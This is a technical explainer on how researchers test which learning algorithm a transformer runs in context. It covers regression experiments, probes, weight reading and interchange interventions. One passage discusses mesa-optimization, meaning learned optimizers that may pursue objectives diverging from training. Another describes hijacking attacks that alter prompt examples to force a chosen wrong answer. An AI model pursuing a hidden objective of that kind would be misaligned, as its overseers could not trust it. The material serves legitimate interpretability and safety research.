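# Testing which algorithm an in-context learner runs: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

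## What does it mean for a transformer to run a learning algorithm on its prompt?

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network with fixed weights to adapt its predictions to examples in its prompt. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by a new French word, will often translate the new word correctly, even though nobody has fine-tuned it for translation. Zhao (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptation in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. The first happens during training, when the weights change across a great many tasks. The second happens when the trained network processes a prompt, and only its internal activations vary with the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

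So the learning has to happen within a single pass through the network. One hypothesis is that during this pass the network carries out a known learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, with the examples in the prompt as its training data. Stating this hypothesis precisely requires a task with well-understood algorithms, a description of what a transformer computes, and a definition of "carries out".

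### The regression test case

The standard task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues. A prompt consists of n pairs (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_n, y_n) followed by a query x. Each x_i is a vector of d numbers, and each label follows the same linear rule, y_i = w·x_i, where the weight vector w is not included in the prompt. The correct answer to the query is w·x. Garg and colleagues set d = 20 and drew the inputs and a new w for every prompt from a standard Gaussian distribution. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters to predict each label from the pairs before it, using squared error as the loss. Training ran for 500,000 updates of 64 prompts each, which included about 32 million different weight vectors.

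The trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. (Least squares, the best possible method on this task, is exact from 20 examples on.) Memory of the training tasks can't explain this accuracy. If the network had picked the best-fitting of the 32 million weight vectors from training, its error would have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5, and it still did about as well as before. They concluded that the network "encodes an algorithm" for linear regression. The results are fair evidence for this over lookup, but they leave open which algorithm it is.

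Linear regression suits the question because statisticians have many well-understood ways of solving it. It is also less trivial than it looks. Although the answer is linear in the query, Zhao points out that it is not linear in the whole prompt, since a good estimate of w involves inverting a matrix built from all the inputs.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are fragments of words; in the regression task they are vectors, usually one for each x_i and one for each y_i, padded with zeros to equal length. At every token position the network holds a vector called the hidden state, which had 256 entries in the network that Garg and colleagues trained. Each layer updates all the hidden states. (Interpretability researchers often call this running vector the residual stream, a name that has nothing to do with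 the regression residuals below.)

A layer does two things. Its attention step adds to the hidden state h_t at position t a weighted sum over the positions up to t:

h_t ← h_t + Σ_{j≤t} a_{tj} V h_j, with a_{tj} proportional to exp((Q h_t)·(K h_j)).

The matrices Q, K and V are part of the trained weights. The coefficients a_{tj} sum to one, and position j contributes a lot when the vector K h_j points in the same direction as Q h_t. A layer normally has several such attention heads, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results. A small feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, a linear readout turns the hidden state at the query's position into the prediction.

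Only the attention step moves information between positions, so the examples can affect the prediction only through sums of this form. Depth also limits the number of rounds of computation, so researchers tend to match layers of the network to steps of an algorithm. Theoretical work often simplifies further to linear attention, in which a_{tj} is the inner product (Q h_t)·(K h_j), without the exponential and the normalisation.

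### The candidate algorithms

Two sums over the examples are enough to state all the candidates:

S = Σ x_i x_i^T and b = Σ y_i x_i.

S is a d-by-d matrix that describes how the inputs spread and overlap. The moment vector b combines the inputs with their labels. Every algorithm below depends on the examples only through S and b.

A small case with d = 2 helps to keep them apart. The prompt has two examples, x_1 = (1, 0) with y_1 = 2 and x_2 = (1, 1) with y_2 = 3, both generated by the rule w = (2, 1). S has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and b is (5, 3). For the query x = (2, 1), the right answer is 5.

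Gradient descent starts from w_0 = 0 and repeats

w_{k+1} = w_k + η Σ (y_i − w_k·x_i) x_i.

The bracket is the regression residual, the error of the current estimate w_k, called the iterate, on example i. Each step moves the estimate along the inputs in proportion to these errors, and η sets the step size. This reduces the squared error on the examples if η is not too large. Written with the two sums, the step gives w_k + η(b − S w_k). In the small case, with η = 0.3, the first iterate is (1.5, 0.9), which predicts 3.9 for the query and leaves residuals of 0.5 and 0.6. The second is (1.83, 1.08), which predicts 4.74.

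*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) constructs weights that make one layer of linear attention perform a step of gradient descent. Starting from w_0 = 0, the prediction after the first step is η Σ y_i (x_i·x), a sum of labels weighted by the inner product of each input with the query, and linear attention computes sums of this form. The construction puts x_i and y_i together in one token. Each layer leaves x_i unchanged and updates the label slot, so that after k layers the slot for example i holds the regression residual y_i − w_k·x_i. The same operation at the query's position accumulates the prediction (up to a sign), and the vector w_k never appears explicitly in the computation.

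Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the number η by a matrix A_k:

w_{k+1} = w_k + A_k Σ (y_i − w_k·x_i) x_i.

The matrix, called the preconditioner, lets the step be longer in some directions than in others. This helps when the inputs vary much more along some directions than along others, because plain gradient descent must then choose a step size small enough for the widest direction and crawls along the narrow ones. Where the preconditioner comes from matters a good deal. It may sit in the trained weights, the same for every prompt. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a single layer of linear attention minimises its training loss on Gaussian regression tasks by taking one step of this kind. If the inputs have variance λ_i along the i-th principal direction, and the gradient is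 averaged over the n examples, the optimal preconditioner scales that direction by

1 / ((n+1)λ_i/n + Σ_k λ_k/n).

For long prompts, this approaches 1/λ_i, the inverse covariance of the training distribution. For short prompts, the second term shrinks the step, so the prediction depends less on a small number of examples.

A network may instead compute the preconditioner from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues' GD++ does something close to this. With each gradient step, it also replaces every input x_i with (I − γS)x_i, where γ is a tunable constant. This corrects for the shape of that prompt's S.

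Newton's iteration goes further and works towards the inverse of S directly:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, with w_k = M_k b.

The matrix M_k is an approximate inverse of S, and each round refines it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, propose this method as the alternative to gradient descent. They start from M_0 = αS with a suitable constant α.

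Gradient descent converges more slowly than Newton's iteration because it multiplies its remaining error by the same matrix, I − ηS, at every step. Newton's iteration instead squares the gap between M_k S and the identity at every step, since I − M_{k+1}S = (I − M_k S)². If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, the number of steps needed to bring the error down to ε grows like κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent and like log κ + log log(1/ε) for Newton's iteration.

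Ridge regression gives its answer as a closed formula,

w = (S + λI)^{-1} b.

The constant λ pulls the estimate towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to noise in the labels. If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ² and the weights come from a Gaussian of variance τ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the best possible prediction. Setting λ = 0 gives least squares. When S has no inverse, least squares uses a pseudo-inverse, which selects the shortest of the weight vectors that fit best. In the small case, ridge regression with λ = 1 yields (1.4, 0.8), and least squares recovers (2, 1) exactly.

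Ridge regression is an odd member of this list. The formula fixes the answer without fixing how to compute the inverse, and a network has to compute it somehow. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, build on a classical identity that updates an inverse when one more example arrives. If P is the inverse so far, adding the example x_i changes it to

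P − P x_i x_i^T P / (1 + x_i^T P x_i).

Starting from P = I/λ and updating P with each example in turn gives (S + λI)^{-1}. A transformer can provably perform one such update in a constant number of layers, with hidden states whose size grows as d²; for a gradient step on one example, a size proportional to d is enough. Such proofs establish that suitable weights exist but don't show whether training finds them.

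### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The network runs gradient descent" can mean any of the following.

- The network's predictions agree with those of gradient descent.
- The network's hidden states contain the quantities that gradient descent computes on the way, such as the iterates or the regression residuals.
- The network uses those quantities as gradient descent does, so that each one determines the next and the last one determines the prediction.

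Agreement in predictions is the weakest of these, as the small example shows. If Newton's iteration starts from M_0 = 0.3 I, which also works, then M_0 b is (1.5, 0.9), the first iterate of gradient descent. One refinement gives a matrix M_1 with the rows (0.42, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.51), and M_1 b is (1.83, 1.08), the second iterate of gradient descent. In general, from a start of M_0 = ηI, Newton's iteration after k rounds gives exactly the estimate of gradient descent after 2^k steps, because squaring the error factor k times raises it to the power 2^k. Their final predictions therefore coincide on every prompt, even though gradient descent corrects a vector using residuals and Newton's iteration refines a matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that, in their own comparisons of predictions and fitted models, "the underlying algorithms could still be different."

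The natural next step is to look inside the model for the algorithm's intermediate quantities. Akyürek and colleagues treat this as a separate investigation from comparing predictions, and call its results preliminary. A quantity may be present only indirectly, or spread across several hidden states. In the gradient-descent construction above, the iterate is present only through the residuals it leaves. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer with hidden states whose size is only proportional to d, which in high dimensions is too small for any one of them to hold the whole matrix M_k. A model can also contain a quantity without using it. Any network that answers every query correctly has information equivalent to w somewhere near its output, however it obtained it, so finding w in a late layer is poor evidence about which algorithm the network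 ran.

The claim about use is causal, and it has consequences that the other two claims lack. Suppose a network takes two gradient steps on the small example and represents the first iterate, (1.5, 0.9), partway through. If an experimenter changed that representation to encode the zero vector, only one effective step would remain, and the prediction should drop from 4.74 to 3.9. If the prediction did not change, the representation would be a by-product. Interchange interventions run such tests systematically by copying a quantity from one prompt's computation into another's.

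The causal claim matters beyond regression because researchers have used this case to argue that trained networks contain learned optimizers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the word mesa-optimization for cases where training, itself an optimization process, produces a network that is also an optimizer. They worry that such a network may pursue its own objective, which agrees with the training objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. By their definition, an optimizer searches internally through possibilities for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective, so whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. Von Oswald and colleagues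 write that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" on regression tasks, and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extend the claim to transformers trained to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. The objective in these cases, squared error on the examples in the context, is harmless. But on Hubinger and colleagues' definition, neither matching predictions nor decodable iterates would establish that the network optimizes it. It also matters which candidate algorithm the network runs, because a network that evaluated the ridge formula directly would reach the minimum of a regression loss without searching for it.

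## How far do matching outputs, decoded variables and inspected weights go?

Researchers can look for an algorithm in a network without altering anything inside it by comparing the network's predictions with the algorithm's, training a decoder to recover the algorithm's quantities from the hidden states, or reading the weights. Between 2022 and 2024, these methods gave answers that seem to conflict. Akyürek and colleagues found least squares, von Oswald and colleagues found gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues found something close to Newton's iteration, all in transformers trained on much the same regression task. Part of the disagreement arises because the networks differed in depth and type of attention. Most of the rest comes from differences in which algorithms each comparison could distinguish.

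### Comparing predictions

Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement between two predictors in two ways. The first is the squared difference between their predictions, averaged over random prompts. The second compares the weight vectors implied by their predictions. To find a predictor's implied weights, they kept the examples fixed, collected its predictions on many queries, and fitted a weight vector to them. In the small case above, a network that predicted 1.5 for the query (1, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1) would have the implied weights (1.5, 0.9), which are the weights after a single gradient step.

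They applied both measures to a 16-layer transformer trained on noise-free problems with d = 8. Its predictions agreed with least squares at almost every prompt length, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averaging, a single gradient step, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and ridge regression all matched the transformer less closely. Prompts with fewer than eight examples are the most informative, because infinitely many weight vectors fit the data and the prediction depends on which one is used. The transformer's predictions followed the shortest such vector, which is the one least squares uses.

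They then added noise to the labels and varied both the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the true weights. In every setting, the ridge constant that best described the transformer was σ²/τ², the one that gives the lowest expected error. The fit is impressive but is weak evidence about the procedure, because training rewards low error, and any network with enough capacity and training should approach the optimal predictor, whatever steps it uses. Akyürek and colleagues themselves place these results at the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level of analysis, which concerns the function a system computes and not how it computes it.

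Small networks can't reach the optimum, so their errors could be more informative about which algorithm they run. Without noise, one-layer transformers came closest to a single gradient step (though not close in absolute terms), networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as algorithmic phases. But which algorithm is closest depends on the list of candidates, and theirs included one step of batch gradient descent but not three or four. A few gradient steps from zero give a shrunken estimate, much as ridge regression does. In the small case, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (1.4, 0.8) and the first gradient iterate is (1.5, 0.9). A four-layer network that took a few gradient steps might well have been assigned to the ridge phase.

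Von Oswald and colleagues made a tighter comparison between one trained layer of linear attention and one step of gradient descent. Each prompt had ten examples in ten dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They tuned the step size of gradient descent on 10,000 tasks, then compared the two predictors' predictions and sensitivities (the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query) on 10,000 others. Both predictors are linear in the query, so these derivatives are their implied weight vectors. The two predictors agreed almost perfectly on both measures.

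They also tested the layer on prompts unlike those in training, with inputs from a wider range, larger true weights, or inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The layer's loss rose along with gradient descent's. A shared failure is better evidence than a shared success, because few of the many methods that predict well also fail in the same way. Gradient descent with a step size tuned for one range of inputs overshoots on larger ones, and so did the trained layer. When they applied the layer repeatedly, which they had not done in training, both it and gradient descent quickly diverged. After they scaled both updates by 0.75, both steadily reduced the loss for 50 steps.

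Plain gradient descent does not fit deeper networks, because linear transformers with several layers outperform the same number of gradient steps. GD++ restored the fit, but for a five-layer network it needed a separate step size and γ at each layer, ten fitted constants in all. That is few compared with the number of weights in the network, so the fit is far from trivial. Still, a method with adjustable constants at every step is a more flexible hypothesis than "gradient descent".

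#### Layer by layer

Fu and colleagues compared how a transformer's errors change across layers with how a candidate algorithm's errors change across steps. They trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention in the set-up of Garg and colleagues. They then froze the model and trained a separate linear readout for each layer to predict the labels from that layer's hidden states, which gave twelve sets of predictions per prompt. For each layer, they listed the errors at every prompt length and looked for the number of steps, k, at which the algorithm's list of errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's.

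From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer, and the last layers matched least squares. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The implied weights showed the same trends.

The contrast was larger on a harder version of the task. Half of the directions in input space had variance 100 and the other half had variance 1, and the directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could correct for the unequal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easy data.

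These experiments rule out the hypothesis that each layer of this network takes one plain gradient step, but they measure only speed and so don't single out Newton's iteration. BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also advanced in proportion to depth, whereas its limited-memory version and the conjugate gradient method lagged behind. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They later added that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) had found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. Because k steps of Newton's iteration correspond to 2^k gradient steps, the same curve can be described as linear progress in Newton steps or exponential progress in gradient steps.

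The same paper shows that the algorithm that best matches a model's error rate can still differ from the model on another test. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model that reads examples one at a time into a limited memory. Its error rate was most like that of Newton's method stopped after five iterations. But when they tested it on examples from earlier in the same prompt, it did better on recent ones than on old ones, while five Newton iterations do equally well on both. An online method, which adjusts its estimate after each new example, also does better on recent examples.

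The layerwise curves also don't directly show the network's own computation. The readout at layer 6 is an addition to the original network. Its success means that the hidden states at layer 6 contain enough information for a prediction of that quality, but it doesn't establish whether layer 7 starts from that prediction and improves it.

### Prompts that break the match

If the inputs stay fixed, the predictions of gradient descent, GD++, Newton's iteration and ridge regression are all proportional to the labels. This property is easy to test from a model's outputs. Multiplying every label in the prompt by 10 should multiply the prediction by 10 and the squared error by 100.

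Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran essentially this test. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions and evaluated it on problems with larger true weights but the same input distribution. At ten times the training scale, the transformer's mean squared error was 10^8 times larger, while gradient descent kept its precision. They present this as evidence that the network does not run gradient descent, but it is equally strong evidence against the other three algorithms as exact descriptions of the network's computation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network approximates one of the four on prompts like those it saw in training. Softmax attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, do not preserve proportionality,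 so an approximation that is good at one scale can be bad at another.

More depth did not produce a more exact algorithm. At first, adding layers improved a transformer's precision faster than adding steps improves gradient descent's, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments, but the gains then leveled off. Networks with 32 and 64 layers differed very little, and the deepest reached a mean squared error of about 10^-8, almost a million times worse than gradient descent achieves at the limit of floating-point arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy entries and apply linear maps with errors around 10^-8, but even eight-layer ones only reached errors around 10^-6 when multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Liu and colleagues also prove that a single-headed layer of softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly.

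For contrast, Liu and colleagues trained two three-layer models without softmax on a different target, the result of one gradient step. Applied repeatedly, these models reached errors of about 10^-13, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems was 10,000 times smaller than for the standard transformer. These results show what a trained network's outputs look like when it does take accurate gradient steps. To get there, Liu and colleagues had to provide the correct iterates during training.

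#### Hijacked prompts

Researchers can also search for prompts on which two predictors disagree. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* with hijacking attacks, which alter a few examples in the prompt so that the network gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. If two predictors run the same algorithm, a prompt that steers one to a chosen answer should also steer the other to that answer.

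An attacker can calculate the attack on one gradient step without a search, because the prediction is a sum with one term per example and changing a single label can move it to any value. In the small case with η = 0.3, the prediction for the query (2, 1) is 0.3(2y_1 + 3y_2), which is 3.9 for the true labels. An attacker who wants the answer 0 sets y_1 to −4.5. Anwar and colleagues derived such attacks for a trained layer of linear attention and found that they moved the prediction almost exactly to the target. On transformers of the GPT-2 type, the same prompts increased the error but did not produce the intended answer at any depth they tried, so these networks do not take a single gradient step.

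Least squares matched the transformers somewhat better. Prompts built to fool a least-squares solver led only some of the transformers to similar predictions. Prompts built to fool the transformers produced a much larger gap between their predictions and the solver's. In both cases, the gap grew as the attacker's target moved away from the right answer.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether attacks on one transformer also worked on others that differed only in the random seed used for training. Each attack altered three inputs per prompt, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The attacks transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers but less well as the networks got larger, even though the networks performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from one seed to the next.

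Networks that respond differently to an attack may be running different algorithms, but an attack is a poor way to establish that. The optimiser that constructs the prompt searches for any weakness in the source network, including small errors in how it approximates an algorithm, and two imperfect implementations of Newton's iteration could have different weaknesses. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether the differences reflect several algorithms or several parameterisations of one. Their results do rule out that all of these networks compute the least-squares answer on every prompt.

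### The same question for language models

The studies so far trained transformers only on regression. Dai and colleagues (2023) made a bolder claim about ordinary language models, which pick up in-context learning while training on text. They compared how such models respond to examples in the prompt with the effect of fine-tuning the same models on those examples, found the two similar, and concluded that in-context learning works like implicit fine-tuning.

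Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a baseline that the original comparison should have included, a network with random weights. An untrained network cannot learn from its prompt, so similarity between its responses to a prompt and to fine-tuning can't be a sign of a learned algorithm. The main measure was the cosine similarity between two changes in the attention layers' outputs, one caused by adding examples to the prompt and the other by fine-tuning on them. Averaged over the five datasets with an untrained comparison, it was about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the trained model scored higher on average (0.22 against 0.15), but not on every dataset.

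The original measure also had a technical flaw. Dai and colleagues rescaled the output vectors to unit length before taking differences, so the original output, common to both conditions, no longer cancelled out. What remained of it made unrelated changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculate that two independent random changes can score 0.25 this way if each is √3 times as long as the original output.

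Their main objection is that when a model processes a prompt, the change at a given layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning, the update to that layer depends on a gradient that travels back from the final loss through all the layers after it. That gradient isn't available when a forward pass would need it. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality, and they devised a form of fine-tuning that respects it by giving each layer its own prediction and loss. Across six datasets, average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, though these scores are still low. The team cautions that the gain may have a mundane cause, such as the modified method's larger updates.

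None of this applies directly to the regression results, because "gradient descent" means something else there. Von Oswald and colleagues describe gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only within the transformer's activations, and its gradient is a simple sum that one layer can compute. Dai and colleagues meant gradients with respect to the transformer's own weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object on different grounds. Gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference, but language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMa-7B on a news classification task with ten orderings of the same eight examples, and found that the output probabilities vary by different amounts under in-context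 learning and fine-tuning by gradient descent.

The argument from order sensitivity, if it works, also counts against Newton's iteration and ridge regression, because they too depend on the examples only through the sums S and b, which stay the same when the examples are reordered. But it assumes that the network would implement these algorithms exactly. In a language model, each position cannot use information from later positions. Suppose such a network approximated two gradient steps by updating the regression residual stored with each example. The first example's residual would reflect a step based on that example alone, while the last one's would reflect a step based on all of them, and this difference would carry over into the second step. Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact batch gradient descent but not approximate versions like this one.

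### Decoding the algorithm's variables

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the hidden states of a frozen network. If it succeeds on new prompts, the hidden states carry information about that quantity. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on a transformer for four-dimensional regression to predict either the moment vector b or the least-squares weight vector. Each probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states over all positions and then applies either a linear map or a small neural network. They trained a separate probe for each prompt length.

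The moment vector became decodable at around layer 7 and the weight vector at around layer 12. The small neural network decoded both better than the linear map did, so the in-context learner encodes these quantities nonlinearly, unlike the theoretical constructions. The probes relied mainly on the position of the latest label. Once there were more than four examples, they drew evenly on the labels after the fourth.

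A common worry is that a powerful probe may compute the target itself. Two safeguards address this. First, the probe averages over positions before it does anything nonlinear, so it cannot multiply each input by its own label and add up the products. Some earlier layer must have helped with this step, and the probes did fail on the input layer. Second, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control transformer on a task in which every weight was always 1, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately from this control. Learning to do regression in context therefore seems to have made the network compute something closely related to b.

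However, this does not help much in choosing between algorithms. All the candidates use b and end at or near the least-squares solution when there is no noise, so a network that followed any of them would have b available before w. To tell them apart, we would have to probe for something that only one candidate computes, such as the approximate inverse M_k or a particular intermediate iterate.

Even then, a successful probe may be decoding a different quantity that is correlated with its target. The standard task makes this likely because its inputs have the same variance in every direction. For long prompts, S is therefore close to n times the identity matrix, and b = Sw is close to nw. With 40 examples in four dimensions, the expected squared distance between b/40 and w is only (d+1)/n = 12.5% of w's squared length. A probe for one vector can therefore approximate it well by decoding the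 other. Inputs with unequal variances that change from prompt to prompt, as in Fu and colleagues' harder task, would weaken the correlation between the two vectors.

A probe can also decode a variable that the network doesn't use. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state, so whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. A vector that was used only at layer 3, or never used, may still be readable at layer 12. The probe can also read directions that the next layer ignores. Higher probe accuracy wouldn't show that the network uses the variable, because accuracy depends only on the hidden states, not on what the rest of the network does with them.

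Von Oswald and colleagues studied how information flows through a two-layer transformer that received inputs and labels as separate tokens. They computed how strongly the first layer's output at each position depends on each token in the prompt. Shortly before the network's loss fell to the level of one gradient step, the first layer's output at each position came to depend only on the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer copying each label next to its input and the second layer taking the gradient step. This interpretation is plausible, and it illustrates that layers and steps need not correspond one to one, since the two-layer network had the loss of a single step. However, the analysis measures dependence only within the first layer, and the copied label's role in the second layer is inferred from the loss.

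### Reading the weights

Weights determine what a network computes on every prompt, including untested ones. If they match those of an algorithm, we don't have to worry that the test prompts missed a difference between the two, or that a decoder computed a variable itself instead of reading it from the network. A match in weights is therefore the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, when it is available.

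One layer of linear attention is simple enough to read. If each token e_i holds an input and its label, the layer adds to token j the vector

U Σ_i e_i (e_i^T R e_j),

where U and R are each a product of two trained matrices. The layer takes one gradient step from zero if R is the identity on the input entries and zero on the label entry, while U passes on only the label, multiplied by the step size (up to a sign).

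Training need not arrive at exactly these numbers, because multiplying U by a constant and dividing R by it doesn't change the layer's output. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this by dividing R by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplying U by the same number. The trained matrices then looked the same as the constructed ones. They also averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained layer and as gradient descent, whereas averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways would normally produce a network that solves it badly. For networks that apply one layer repeatedly, the same procedure worked with GD++ as the reference, and the additional terms that transform the inputs were visible in the matrices.

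Ahn and colleagues explain why training should end up there. They proved, as described earlier, that a preconditioned gradient step is the best one such layer can do on Gaussian tasks. When the inputs have the same variance in all directions, the preconditioner reduces to a single number, c = n/(n+d+1), which multiplies the gradient averaged over the n examples.

A short calculation gives the same number and shows what is at stake. The step produces the estimate cSw/n. Its expected squared error, on the scale where always answering zero scores 1, is

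1 − 2c + c²(n+d+1)/n.

A small c leaves most of w unlearned. A large c amplifies the random differences between S/n and the identity matrix, which are large when n is not much larger than d. The expression is smallest at c = n/(n+d+1), where it equals (d+1)/(n+d+1).

The theorem describes the best possible weights, but because the loss is not convex, it does not guarantee that training finds them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) soon proved that training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to the optimum from a suitable starting point, so in this one case the proof agrees with what was observed.

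The theorem covers a very limited case. For d = 20 and n = 40, its formula gives an error of 21/61, or about 0.34. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006 on the same task. A network with an error that low must be doing something well beyond what the theorem covers, and none of the available extensions covers it either.

Ahn and colleagues' results for more layers are weaker. They restrict the weights so that each layer can change only the label slot and compare only inputs with inputs. They then prove that, for any number of layers, the loss has stationary points, or points arbitrarily close to stationary, at which every layer uses the inverse covariance of the training inputs as its preconditioner. A stationary point need not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have several stationary points. In experiments with three layers, five dimensions and 20 examples,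 training converged to the predicted weights, with a loss close to zero.

The restriction limits how much this result proves. Every network of the restricted form performs preconditioned gradient descent, whatever values its matrices contain, so training could choose the preconditioners but not an algorithm outside that family, such as Newton's iteration. A looser restriction, which also lets each layer transform the inputs, leads to GD++ when the input variances are equal. There too, the form of the weights determines much of the result before training begins.

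Without such restrictions, the weights become hard to read even for linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the predictions of a trained network with five separately weighted layers agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++, yet averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss. A change of scale in one layer can compensate for a change in another, so the simple correction no longer suffices. The averaging test therefore doesn't show whether the two networks are the same up to some more complicated rescaling or compute the same predictions differently.

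A single softmax attention layer with one head could not match the loss of a gradient step. Ahn and colleagues also analysed a nonlinear layer that replaces negative attention scores with zero. With equal input variances and one more restriction on the weights, its optimal matrices have the same form as for linear attention, up to scale. But only examples whose inner product with the query has one particular sign contribute to the sum, so the layer takes a gradient step on roughly half of the examples, and on a different half for each query. The same pattern of weights can therefore correspond to different computations, depending on the operations around it.

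Researchers have so far compared language models' weights with the constructions only crudely. For a hidden state the size of LLaMa-7B's, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. Shen and colleagues counted near-zero entries in the real matrices and found far fewer. They also followed GPT-J, another language model, through part of its training. Its weights drifted steadily while its in-context accuracy on the news task hardly changed, so if GPT-J runs gradient descent in context, it does so with many different settings of the weights.

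The drift is a fair argument against any search for one special set of weights. The count of zeros is less convincing, because the same construction in rotated coordinates does exactly the same thing with matrices that have hardly any zeros. Rank would be a better property to check, because rotation doesn't change it. The product of the key and query matrices should respond to the directions that carry inputs and ignore those that carry labels. Applying this test to a language model would first require identifying both sets of directions in its hidden state.

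## What is an interchange intervention, and what does passing one show?

An interchange intervention changes one part of a network's computation and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network ran the proposed algorithm. By contrast, comparing predictions, decoding hidden states and reading weights all leave the computation unchanged. To use interchange interventions, we need a way of describing networks and algorithms that defines what it means to change one part and leave the rest alone.

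### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule, its mechanism, that computes its value from those of other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for both networks and algorithms. A network's variables are its inputs, hidden-state entries and outputs, and its trained weights define the mechanisms. Two steps of gradient descent also form a causal model, in which the examples and w_0 determine w_1, the examples and w_1 determine w_2, and w_2 and the query determine the prediction.

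An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. All the other mechanisms stay the same, so the change affects only variables that depend on that variable. For example, setting w_1 to a new value changes w_2 and the prediction, but not the examples or w_0.

In an interchange intervention, the constant comes from another run of the same model. The experimenter takes the value that the variable has on a source prompt and inserts it into the run on a base prompt. Setting the variable to zero would be simpler but less informative. If a network breaks down when part of its hidden state is zero, it needs that part for something, but the breakdown doesn't reveal what the part encodes. A value from a real run corresponds, if the hypothesis is right, to a known value in the algorithm, which then predicts a specific new output. (Many papers call such swaps activation patching, a term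 that some also use for other edits to hidden states.)

### One swap, step by step

A common test case is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, that is, if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). For example, the answer is True for (1, 1, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 1, 4), and False for (1, 1, 2, 4).

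At least three algorithms solve this task perfectly:

- The both-equalities algorithm computes Y1 = (x1 = x2) and Y2 = (x3 = x4), then compares them.
- The left-equality algorithm computes only Y1 in advance. Its last step works from Y1, x3 and x4.
- The first-object algorithm stores x1 and leaves all the comparisons to the last step.

The algorithms give the same answer on every input, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart. But they have different intermediate variables, so they have different implications for what an experimenter can swap.

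The following small network simplifies one that Geiger and colleagues (2025) built by hand. Its hidden layer computes two distances, p = |x1 − x2| and q = |x3 − x4|. Its output layer computes

s = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

and answers False if s is positive and True otherwise. When exactly one pair matches, one distance is zero and s is a tenth of the other, so it is positive. When both pairs match, s is zero, and when neither does, s is negative for these objects.

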